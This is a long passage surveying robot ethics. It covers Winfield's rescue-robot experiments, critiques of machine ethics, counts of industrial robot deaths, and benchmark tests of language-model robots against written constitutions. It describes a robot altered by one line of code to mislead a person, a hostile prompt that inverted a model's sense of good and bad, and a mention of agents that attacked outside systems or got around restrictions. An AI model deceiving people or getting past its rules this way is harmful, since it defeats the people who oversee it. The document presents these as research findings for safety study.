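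The duty to rescue was much harder for them to handle. They suggested labeling each condition with whose actions the agent should watch, so that it could protect a file from "Sam" or "everyone" as well as from itself. Then they listed reasons why this might go badly. The agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do and might tidy up while he is still working. Users would probably find it extremely annoying. It might also refuse useful work and spend all its time checking whether anyone was about to do something dangerous.

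### A robot that simulates its choices

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, took up the duty to rescue with real machines. Winfield wanted to find out whether a robot could be more than safe. The group gave a robot a "consequence engine", which contains a simulation of the robot and its surroundings. It works in a loop:

1. It lists the actions the robot could take next.
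2. It simulates each action for ten seconds ahead, including what anyone nearby is likely to do.
3. It scores how dangerous each result would be for the robot and for each person.
4. It uses those scores to influence what the robot does.

The engine repeats the loop every half second and can test about 30 actions each time. It runs alongside the robot's normal controller. In an article on Robohub, Winfield compares it to a governor, because it blocks bad actions and leaves the rest to the controller.

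Suppose a robot and a human are both walking toward a hole that only the robot can detect. The group's example gives a score of 0 to a safe result, 4 to a slow collision and 10 to a fall:

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right, into the human's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

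A robot that considered only itself would go left or stand still. Winfield's rule is that the robot picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. If she is equally safe whatever it does, it picks the action that is safest for itself. Here it goes right and risks bumping into her, because a collision is less dangerous for her than a fall. The group notes that the rule closely matches the First Law, but does not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

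The rule puts human safety strictly above everything else, but its scores are coarse, so a one in ten million risk doesn't stop the robot from delivering the sheets. Any risk too small to show up in the simulation counts as 0, so most of the time the human's safety score is the same whatever the robot does, and the robot can get on with its work. By choosing the scores, the engineers set the risk threshold that the First Law lacks.

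In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield also explains that this makes the robot a consequentialist, meaning it judges actions by their results. A simulation can estimate those results. He finds it much harder to imagine how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

### One person in danger, then two

The experiments used small wheeled robots. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the consequence engine, which ran on a nearby laptop. An overhead tracking system supplied the positions. Another robot, H, stood in for the human. The hole was a marked square 60 centimetres across. H could not detect the hole but swerved to avoid collisions, so A could save H by getting in its way.

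When A was alone, it always steered around the hole on the way to its goal. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, turned H aside and then carried on. This worked in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not say how many runs there were.

They then added a second stand-in, H2, and arranged for A to notice both at about the same time. They ran this test 33 times:

| Stand-ins rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
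|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post with the same title that A clearly had time to save one of them even in the 14 runs where it saved neither. It dithered: it started toward one, detected the other, and changed direction until it was too late for both.

Even brief dithering can keep A from saving either H or H2. Suppose H and H2 will each reach the hole in 8 seconds, and A can cut off either of them in 6. If A drives toward H for 1.5 seconds and then turns around, it needs 1.5 seconds to get back to where it started and another 6 to reach H2. That makes 9 seconds, and by then both H and H2 have fallen in.

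Winfield deliberately gave A no rule for choosing between them. He wanted to see what would happen in an evenly balanced dilemma, and he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. But an engineer could have prevented most of these failures without an ethicist. Nobody thinks saving neither is better than saving either, so A could have used Clarke's remedy for a stuck robot and picked one at random. The ethical question would have been harder if H had stood for one person and H2 for a group.

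Tests like these cover only some of the possible situations. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine so that a program could check every possible run. To keep the number of runs finite, they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that no human ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. They did prove that a human never fell if the robot knew of the danger and had a safe path to that person. Such a proof shows that the robot follows its rule in the simplified world, but someone still has to judge whether the rule is a good one.

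### Changing one line of code

Winfield has also raised one of the more worrying objections to his own research. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) imagine a robot called Walter who helps a woman bet on which cup hides a ball. Walter can see through the cups. To help her, he has to know that she wants to win, predict which cup she will choose, and know that she will believe him if he points to another.

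They built a version with two humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall. One stood in for the woman and walked toward one of two buttons, one correct and one incorrect. The second robot knew which was correct and could do nothing, walk to a button, or point to one. This robot scored each possible result between 0 and 1, based on how far the woman would end up from the incorrect button. If the buttons are a metre apart, their formula gives about 0.08 if she ends up at the incorrect one and almost exactly 1 if she ends up at the correct one.

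The ethical robot chose whatever gave her the highest score. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line so that the robot used the negative of her score:

| Where she is heading | Robot's choice | Her score | Negative of her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect button | Do nothing | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Incorrect button | Point to the correct one | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Correct button | Do nothing | 1.00 | −1.00 |
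| Correct button | Point to the incorrect one | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The altered robot still picked the highest number, so it kept quiet when she was wrong and misled her when she was right. After another change to the same line, it used its own score, went to the correct button itself and ignored her.

A robot can use its knowledge of a person to help her or to harm her. A hacker can also disable an ordinary robot's safety sensor, but that robot would have no information about what its victim wanted or how to fool her. Vanderelst and Winfield, who work on machine ethics themselves, considered making a robot check its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse requires regulation and law, and that machine ethics can't replace rules for builders.

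### Do robots need ethics at all?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make the most thorough attack on machine ethics in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They examine the reasons machine ethicists give for their work and reject all of them. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills until someone offers better reasons.

Machine ethicists often say that robots will inevitably need ethics because they will work in hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Nobody expects a therapy dog in an old people's home to reason about ethics. They also describe Corti, a program on which lives depend. It listens to emergency calls and warns the operator if the caller may be having a heart attack, but the operator makes the decision.

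Winfield agrees that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher who also contributed to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, answers that Corti is a poor test because it only supports a human operator. If a service replaced its operators with a machine that sent the ambulances itself, the machine would take over the moral part of their job. Society can forbid this, but Fossa doubts that only moral considerations will influence the decision. Formosa and Ryan add that a driverless car about to crash has no time to consult anyone. These replies show that some machines may need ethics if people choose to automate certain jobs completely, which is weaker than claiming that explicit ethical agents are inevitable.

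**Preventing harm.** Lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors to prevent injuries, but nobody gives these machines moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins write that a robot designed to prevent injuries should be called a safe robot. They worry that the word "moral" encourages people to believe that a robot cares about them.

Fossa replies with the example of a patient who is clear-minded but too weak to feed herself, and who decides to stop eating. A robot could keep feeding her without physically hurting her, but many people would still think this was wrong. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, would combine safety with a limited kind of ethics. His example is an automated wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls because her independence matters, but takes them back if she is about to run into somebody.

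Some machine ethicists argue that robots are becoming too complicated for engineers to predict, and so need ethics to govern their own behaviour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such machines operate. Nobody could predict the moves of AlphaGo, Google's program for playing the board game Go, but those moves could not hurt anyone.

This works for a board game, but as Formosa and Ryan point out, a car that stays away from people is not much use. Robbins has suggested special zones for driverless cars, with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan answer that this would leave people with more dangerous human drivers everywhere else, and that a car could still break down or an animal could get in. Even so, complexity is an odd reason to add ethical reasoning, which makes the robot more complicated still. Winfield also rejects this reason. He thinks all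 robots are somewhat unpredictable in the real world, and that ethical ones would need tougher testing than others.

**Public trust.** Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people are supposed to trust the program, its designer or the process that produced it. They also think it is inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and then expect people to trust them. The Andersons would earn users' trust by showing them the principle behind each decision and the cases that principle came from. Winfield wants an old person to be able to ask her robot what it would do if she fell, and to get a plain answer. But he doubts that ethical behaviour in itself would increase trust, and he noted in 2019 that nobody had tested this in field trials. Formosa and Ryan think it could even reduce trust, for instance if a robot deceived a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine.

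*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) draws on research into contestable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can challenge. The patient can learn from an explanation why the robot refused her request, but to contest the refusal she also needs someone with the power to reverse it.

A robot with ethics could prevent misuse by refusing to take part in a crime. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. For example, a car that won't start when it detects alcohol on the driver's breath could stop a woman who has been drinking from escaping a violent partner. It is also unclear whether a robot should refuse an old man who asks for a fourth glass of wine.

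Formosa and Ryan use the first example to argue the opposite, since an ordinary breath-testing car can't consider the woman's danger. Poulsen, however, thinks such a device should never make ethical decisions, because either answer might get someone killed. The philosopher Erica Neely says that whether a robot should fetch the man's wine depends on what the robot is for. If he accepted it to look after his health, it should probably refuse, though not if he is dying and the wine is a comfort. A robot that merely fetches things should fetch the wine, just as a stick for reaching high shelves works whatever its owner is reaching for. Neely still considers misuse a bad reason to build ethical robots, because people can misuse almost anything.

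One argument for giving robots ethical rules is that they could make better moral judgements than people, because they would not get tired or favour their relatives. Arkin has made a similar case for armed robots with his "ethical governor". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that nobody can call a robot's judgement better without a standard of moral truth, that good judgement may require emotions, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them.

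The Andersons would let machines act alone only where ethicists agree on the answer. Formosa and Ryan argue more narrowly that in an emergency a driver reacts by instinct, while a car has time to apply a considered rule. That is plausible, but the car's advantage comes from people having thought about the rule beforehand. After watching his own robot hesitate, Winfield calls it a fallacy that robots can resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans.

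Building an ethical machine might teach people about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt it, because ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason. In reply, the Andersons can cite the principle their program found. Winfield thinks building a simple model of moral behaviour reveals things that are hard to learn from human subjects.

This reason supports researching robots with ethical rules but not selling them. The moratorium that van Wynsberghe and Robbins want would stop only sales, so Winfield could continue his experiments. In 2019 he called the moratorium premature, but only because nobody had started to develop such robots commercially.

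### When a robot has to choose whom to help

Most of the remaining disagreement is about what safety covers. Formosa and Ryan accept that safety is enough for a toaster, but they think it is not enough when doing nothing would let someone come to harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, or when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. Even then, they would give the decision to a robot only if leaving it to a human was impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

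The critics have a good answer to some of these cases. Keith Miller and colleagues wrote of Winfield's experiment that making the robot more capable would solve its problem, but making it more ethical would not. They are right about the 14 runs in which the robot saved nobody. A faster robot might have saved both H and H2, which would have removed the need to decide which of them mattered more.

But greater capability can't remove every conflict. If a robot nurse has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it, better arms or sensors won't produce another dose. Somebody has to decide whether the drug goes to the sicker patient, the younger one or the one who arrived first, and people who care equally about safety can disagree about that.

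This doesn't mean that the robot has to do the ethical reasoning. Alejandro Rosas, another philosopher in the group that replied to the critics, thinks that the law should settle such dilemmas for driverless cars and that the cars should simply comply. They would then be implicit ethical agents, like cash machines. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves toward the smaller number. They call it a simple explicit ethical agent because it swerves to maximise total happiness. A safety engineer could write the same code to minimise expected injuries, and the car would behave the same way. In both cases, people made the ethical choice when they decided what the car should count.

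The label matters less than whether people can decide in advance what a robot will do. Suppose a man and a woman fall in different rooms of a care home, and the only nurse is ten minutes away. A robot with a fixed rule calls the nurse and goes to the nearer resident, who may be the man with a bruised knee rather than the woman who is bleeding. Its builders could add rules for bleeding and head injuries, but they would eventually miss something. A robot that compared the injuries itself might go to the woman, but it might also misjudge how badly each person was hurt, and the home's manager could not have told either family beforehand what it would do.

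## What the record of robot injuries and deaths shows

Factory robots have caused deaths since 1979, though care robots that choose between injured residents barely exist yet. People who fear robots cite the factory deaths as a warning, but sceptics of that fear also cite them because none of the robots intended harm.

### Robert Williams and Kenji Urada

Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. A five-storey robotic system stored metal castings there and fetched them with one-ton carts that had mechanical arms. On 25 January 1979 the system was giving wrong readings of its stock, so Williams climbed into the racks to get parts by hand. The carts were still running, and one hit him from behind and killed him instantly. The system kept running, and his colleagues found him half an hour later.

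Williams's family sued Litton Industries, whose subsidiary had built the system. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family said the system had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near. A jury awarded them $10 million in 1983. Litton eventually settled without admitting negligence and tried to recover the money from Ford, which had let Williams enter the racks without locking off the power. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against Litton in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (Levin, 1989).

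On 4 July 1981, Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, went to check a faulty robot. Opening the safety barrier would have cut the robot's power, but Urada jumped over the barrier. He then apparently started the robot by accident, and it pinned him against another machine. His colleagues did not know how to stop it. Kawasaki had built the robot under licence from Unimation, Engelberger's company.

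Japanese officials did not disclose the death until December. Early the next year, an American newspaper column announced that a "forbidden fruit" had been tasted in the robotic Garden of Eden. The column is a strong example of Barthelmess and Furbach's claim that religion shapes how people see robots. But the Japanese investigators found that the workers did not know the machines well enough and that the machines were not sufficiently regulated. The plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around its other two.

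In 1985 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, blamed most robot accidents on human error and mentioned the 1981 death of Urada, a repairman in Japan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. Urada did make a mistake, but somebody also chose a barrier that a repairman could jump over. Murphy and Woods warn that the label "human error" often hides such decisions.

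### Forty-one deaths in 26 years

The most complete American count is in Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). Layne worked at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. The national census of fatal work injuries had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its short accident descriptions for terms such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match. Layne counted a worker who fell while repairing a robot, but not one who normally used robots and died in an unrelated way.

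Layne found 41 deaths, 34 of them (83%) involving stationary robots. In 32 cases (78%), the description mentioned that a robot moving under its own power had hit or crushed the worker. Maintenance was mentioned in 24 descriptions (58.5%). Of the 17 that specified the task, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case from Washington state, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was pulling debris out of it.

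The true share of maintenance deaths is probably higher, because the earlier descriptions were less detailed. Maintenance appeared in 42% of descriptions from the first half of the period and 73% from the second. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern in Japan, where accidents most often happened after people entered a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection.

Layne's total is probably also too low, because the search would have missed descriptions that called the machine a "manipulator". EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, gives an earlier NIOSH figure of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne's total over a shorter period. The older record is even less complete. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) described a death in July 1984 as the first publicly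 documented one in the United States, although Williams had died five years earlier. The robot pinned the victim against a "safety pole". He had 15 years' experience and was among the plant's most skilled robot operators.

### A rough death rate

To calculate a death rate, we need to know how many robots were in use, and Layne gives no figure for the United States. Industry estimates suggest very roughly 50,000 industrial robots in the early 1990s and 250,000 by 2017. If we take the midpoint, 150,000, as the average, 26 years gives 26 × 150,000 = 3.9 million robot-years, where one robot-year is one robot in use for a year. The rate for 41 deaths is then 41 ÷ 3.9, or about 10.5 per million robot-years.

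| Assumed average number of robots | Robot-years | Deaths per million robot-years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.6 million | 15.8 |
| 150,000 | 3.9 million | 10.5 |
| 200,000 | 5.2 million | 7.9 |

The earlier count of 61 deaths over 24 years would raise the middle estimate to about 17. But seven of the deaths Layne counted involved mobile robots, which counts of industrial robots usually leave out, and including those deaths makes the rate look too high. A fair estimate is around 10 deaths a year per million robots, and quite possibly double that.

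The rate of deaths per robot has probably fallen. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while the number of robots grew several times over. Rachman and colleagues put the number of industrial robots in use worldwide at around 5 million, with the largest share in China. If the American rate applied everywhere, industrial robots would kill about 50 people a year, but equipment and enforcement differ so much between countries that this figure only indicates the rough scale.

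For comparison, American road traffic kills about 140 people a year for every million vehicles. Factory robots look much safer than cars by this measure, but most of them operate behind fences, where they have less contact with people than cars do.

### Injuries at work

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they are a better measure of everyday risk. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims, the largest set of robot injury claims anyone had studied. About 85% involved medical care only or no more than seven days off work. A fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, which can happen without the robot touching anyone.

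Claims fell by 51% over the period, even though American factories were installing more robots. But workplace injuries of all kinds also fell in those years, and without a count of Ohio's robots, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from safer machines.

Suresh and colleagues also classified three-quarters of the claims as involving robotic arms used in a space shared with people. But the reviewers had only one to three sentences about each injury, and few arms designed for shared spaces were on sale before about 2010, so many of the machines were probably ordinary industrial arms that someone was working beside. The figure is therefore weak evidence that robots designed to work without fences are dangerous.

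Employers must report more serious accidents to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly breaking legs and feet. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

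A 2021 accident at Tesla's factory in Texas suggests that little had changed since Williams's death. An engineer began work on three robots without realising that one was still switched on. It pinned him against a surface and dug its claws into his back and arm until a colleague pressed the emergency stop. Fortune (2023) takes this account from The Information, which relied on two unnamed witnesses, but Tesla did report to the county that a robot had caused a cut or open wound.

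### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are robots that operate around the public without a fence. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour, so she was roughly 110 metres away, and a car can brake to a stop from that speed in under 30 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time it restarted its prediction of her path. It made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it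 to do to avoid false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking during self-driving tests. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

Uber's engineers could have saved Herzberg by leaving the car's standard automatic emergency braking switched on. A First Law in the software would not have helped, because the car never recognised her as a pedestrian.

Driverless cars have since done much better. In a peer-reviewed study, Waymo's own researchers compared the 56.7 million miles its taxis had driven without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death, though the second figure is based on only a handful of crashes. The distance is too short to tell whether the taxis kill fewer people, since American drivers average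 only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

### Humanoids in front of crowds

The record for humanoid robots is much smaller, and most of it comes from shows in China. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports of incidents, so its details need some caution. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes the worst injury in this record. A robot made by the Chinese company Unitree kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while demonstrating martial arts at a science museum in Xiangyang. She lost four teeth, and the museum's operator reached a settlement with her family.

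Three other reported injuries are similar:

- In Chengdu, a humanoid collided with an elderly spectator and injured them, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026).
- In a shopping mall in Shaanxi, a dancing robot hit a child in the face and continued its routine. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes this to a failure to detect the child.
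- At an amusement park in Xinjiang on 1 June 2026, a Unitree G1 kicked a boy in the stomach. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) quotes a Chinese newspaper's statement that he "was not seriously hurt". The AI Incident Database lists remote-control systems among those allegedly involved, so a person may have been steering.

A court may reject the allegations in a lawsuit. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it fired him for poor performance. His case concerns a hazard rather than an injury. In another suit, a parking attendant in Tempe alleges that a delivery robot knocked her down and injured her in 2023, according to KYMA's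 *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). That robot is a small wheeled vehicle, so the case is not evidence about humanoids.

Viral videos are weaker evidence because they rarely show who was controlling the robot or what happened beforehand. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes a Unitree robot that thrashed while hanging from a crane but injured nobody. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that kicked an engineer while copying human movements.

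In a video from February 2026, a man tried to stop a G1 from tipping over, and the robot kicked him in the nose as it struggled to get up. According to Futurism, Eren Chen, who shared the footage and claims to work for another robotics company, wrote that the developers had trained the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. If so, this is a simple physical case of harm without malice, in which the robot pursues a goal that leaves out the people nearby. It is still far from Russell's coffee robot, which has to predict what a person will do and act to prevent it, whereas the G1 only had to move its legs.

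### What past safety can prove

The sceptics are right that these deaths are not early signs of a revolt. Williams, Urada and most of the workers in Layne's study died because a machine started or kept moving while they were within reach. Power locks, better sensors and better procedures could have prevented many of the deaths.

But these deaths also count against the broader claim that robots pose no real danger. Asimov expected robots to be dangerous in the way other machines are, and they have been. His laws would not have worked in these factories, though, because most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings (Murashov et al., 2016).

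Forty years without a revolt by welding arms doesn't show whether intelligent machines would ever turn on people, because evidence favours one view over another only if the two views predict different things. Someone who thinks that intelligent machines will never turn on people expects a welding arm not to rebel. So does someone who thinks that a capable machine with its own plans might resist being switched off, because a welding arm has no plans.

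The death rate is also low partly because engineers fenced robots off from people. They did this because robots were dangerous, and later standards made it routine. A company that puts a robot in a kitchen removes that protection, which helped make earlier robots look safe.

Even for ordinary accidents, humanoids have not been in use long enough to show much about their safety. Suppose they had run for 50,000 robot-years without killing anyone. If their true death rate is *r* per robot-year, the chance of seeing no deaths in *N* robot-years is about e^(−*rN*). That chance falls to about 5% when *rN* = 3, so a record with no deaths rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/*N*. For 50,000 robot-years, that limit is 60 deaths per million robot-years, about six times the rough rate for factory robots. Humanoids would need about 300,000 robot-years without a death to show, with the same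 confidence, that their rate was no higher than that of factory robots. Even then, the result would apply only to the places and tasks in which they had worked.

### Records worth keeping

Hours spent near people would be a better measure than robot-years. If a humanoid in a fenced warehouse has someone within reach 1% of the time, a million hours of work there include only 10,000 hours near people. A robot that helps a frail person at home could reach that total in a few years. Robots meant for close contact are only now arriving. In September 2026, Agility unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely near people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

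Deaths are too rare to be useful early on, so companies should also report falls, unplanned contact and how hard the robot hit. Each report should include the software version and whether a person was steering the robot. Investigators in Washington state still search injury records by keyword, and the CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* says a standard classification of robot injuries would help. Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, which offers a model for reporting on humanoids. Injuries from home robots need a separate data source, such as hospital records, because workplace registers leave out children, residents and visitors.

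None of this would show whether robots are beginning to behave like the software agents that attacked outside computers in 2026. To find that out, companies would have to record how often a robot keeps going after someone tells it to stop, or gets around a restriction to finish its task. An injury register would not include a robot that took another route past a locked door without hurting anyone.

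## Whether robots run by language models can follow written rules

An injury register can't show whether a robot obeys its rules, and until recently no robot could read a rule. Wilson's objection that Asimov's laws are in English is no longer enough to rule them out, because anyone can type the First Law into the instructions that a robot run by a language model receives before each task.

To obey a written law, a robot has to read it, recognise from its camera that it applies, choose an action that respects it, and then move without breaking the law. Most tests so far cover only the easiest part, judging a situation that somebody has already described in words.

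### An office robot with a constitution

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe a fleet of wheeled robots, each with a camera and one arm, that spent seven months in four office buildings practising simple tasks. The purpose was to collect training data. The robots made about 77,000 attempts, and one person usually supervised three to five of them. Nobody gave the robots a list of tasks. Instead, the system worked in a loop:

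1. A robot drives to a place with some objects, and a model that can describe pictures lists what the camera shows.
2. A language model reads this description, together with a list of rules, and proposes tasks such as putting a snack on the counter.
3. A language model checks each proposed task against the same rules. It either accepts the task or rejects it and gives a reason.
4. The system picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it, sometimes with a person steering by remote control.

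Ahn and colleagues call the list a robot constitution. They borrowed the idea from Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises its own answers against written principles. The constitution begins with the Three Laws, with two changes. The First Law omits the duty to prevent harm, because these robots could do very little. Self-protection moves above obedience, because people were more likely to endanger a robot through their requests than the other way round. Bourne had defended the same order in his reply to McCauley.

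The rest of the constitution is much more specific. The robot must not attempt tasks involving people or animals, touch anything sharp or electrical, lift anything heavier than a book, or try a job that needs two arms. These rules probably did more for safety than the First Law, since a robot that avoids every task involving people rarely has to judge whether an action would injure someone.

To test the constitution, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes containing things the robots should leave alone, including knives, lifelike toy animals and people. They then removed the rules from one step or both. The table gives the share of tasks that were safe and feasible:

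| Instructions for proposing tasks | Without the later check | With a check against the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Encouragement to propose unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| The constitution | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The rules changed what the model proposed. But even with the constitution at both steps, five of the 30 tasks that passed the check were unsuitable, and the check had rejected ten suitable ones.

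The check worked best on outrageous suggestions. When the instructions encouraged tasks like poking someone with a pen, it caught 34 of the 36 bad ones. In ordinary use it did much worse. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 259 proposed tasks and found 31 that the system should have rejected, but the check had caught only 17. The other 14 all came up when a person was due to steer the robot, and that person refused them.

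Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) says that prompting a model with rules cannot guarantee safety. The robots therefore stopped if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight. Staff also removed dangerous objects from the rooms during normal operation.

### Rules from hospital records

Ahn and colleagues wrote their constitution by hand, but no one can write a rule for every way a robot could hurt someone. A robot that never hits anyone can still harm a person with a peanut allergy by serving them peanuts. Roboticists call avoiding this kind of harm semantic safety, because it depends on understanding what a situation means. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on Google DeepMind's robot models, describes it as following "innumerable" commonsense constraints on working among people.

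In March 2025 Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV Benchmark to measure this kind of safety. Its developers used AI models to turn photographs of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries into situations where a robot might do something undesirable. People judged what the robot should do. The researchers gave a model a constitution and an instruction, and asked it whether the instruction would violate the constitution. The model's score is the share of its answers that matched the human judgement.

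The developers also automated the writing of constitutions. A model drafted rules from the data, then generated situations in which a rule would give the wrong answer and amended the rule. The First Law, for example, would prevent a robot surgeon from cutting a patient open, so the amended law requires robots to minimise harm instead of forbidding it.

That repair would also let a robot lift the shelf off the trapped worker, but it doesn't specify how many bruises are as bad as one death. It resembles the exception Williamson's humanoids allowed themselves.

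Judgements made under the best constitution on the benchmark matched people's 84.3% of the time, which still leaves about one in six wrong. A model generated that constitution, and it did better than both constitutions written by people and no constitution.

### Asking a model what Skynet should do

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) ran a closely related test of Asimov's laws in *SciFi-Benchmark*, using questions from fiction. They had Google's Gemini model recall moments from 824 films, television series, novels and scientific books in which a robot or AI made an important decision. For each moment, the model described the situation without the characters' names, stated what the machine did, and invented better and worse alternatives.

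People checked a much smaller part, which has 51 questions with 264 answers, drawn from six works, including *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator* and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In one question, a defence computer has decided that its creators are the greatest threat to stability and is about to launch a nuclear strike. The possible answers include launching the strike and holding off to consult human experts. Three people marked each answer as desirable, undesirable or neutral. The main results cover only the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

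The fictional machines' own decisions matched the human judgements just 21.2% of the time. This figure is about plots more than machines, because a Skynet that consulted its creators would have made a very short film. Sermanet and colleagues then tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with different constitutions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a hostile one that told it to swap its ideas of good and bad:

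| Constitution | Agreement, ordinary prompt | Agreement, hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Hippocratic oath | 93.7% | 64.6% |
| Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

With the ordinary prompt, the Three Laws scored well, and after one automatic amendment they had the highest score in the table. A language model could use even Asimov's own vague wording to give the answer people wanted nine times in ten, although Clarke had expected any official version of the laws to end up as generalities that no programmer could use.

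Some of the rise from 79.4% without a constitution to 91.0% with one may come from an easier question. The researchers asked a model with rules whether an answer violated them, but had to ask a model without rules whether an answer was desirable, which is more ambiguous. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this put the model without rules at a disadvantage.

The gain from the amendment is also small, at nine answers out of 189, from 172 (91.0%) to 181 (95.8%). Chance alone could move a score of 91% by about four points either way, and probably by more here, because each question has several answers. Sermanet and colleagues also tried 182 constitutions, and the best score among so many probably owes a little to luck.

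There are other reasons not to expect a real robot to score 95.8%. Questions that people answer unanimously tend to be easy, and three people are too few to represent humanity. Gemini had written the questions from memory and may have recognised the stories. It also got some of the stories' details wrong, including Skynet's reason for attacking. Most importantly, the model only judged answers it was given, and did not have to detect the problem, generate the options or physically act.

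### What one amendment did under a hostile prompt

The amendment that helped with the ordinary prompt sharply reduced agreement with the hostile one, from 70.9% under Asimov's wording to 45.0% under the amended wording, which is worse than chance.

Sermanet and colleagues think specific rules are more robust than general ones because a model can apply them without judging what is good. Their example is a rule not to leave a fenced area. A model whose judgments of good and bad have been reversed can still identify which side of the fence the robot is on. But "Do what is best for humanity" depends entirely on the model's judgment of what is best, so it offers little protection once someone has reversed that judgment.

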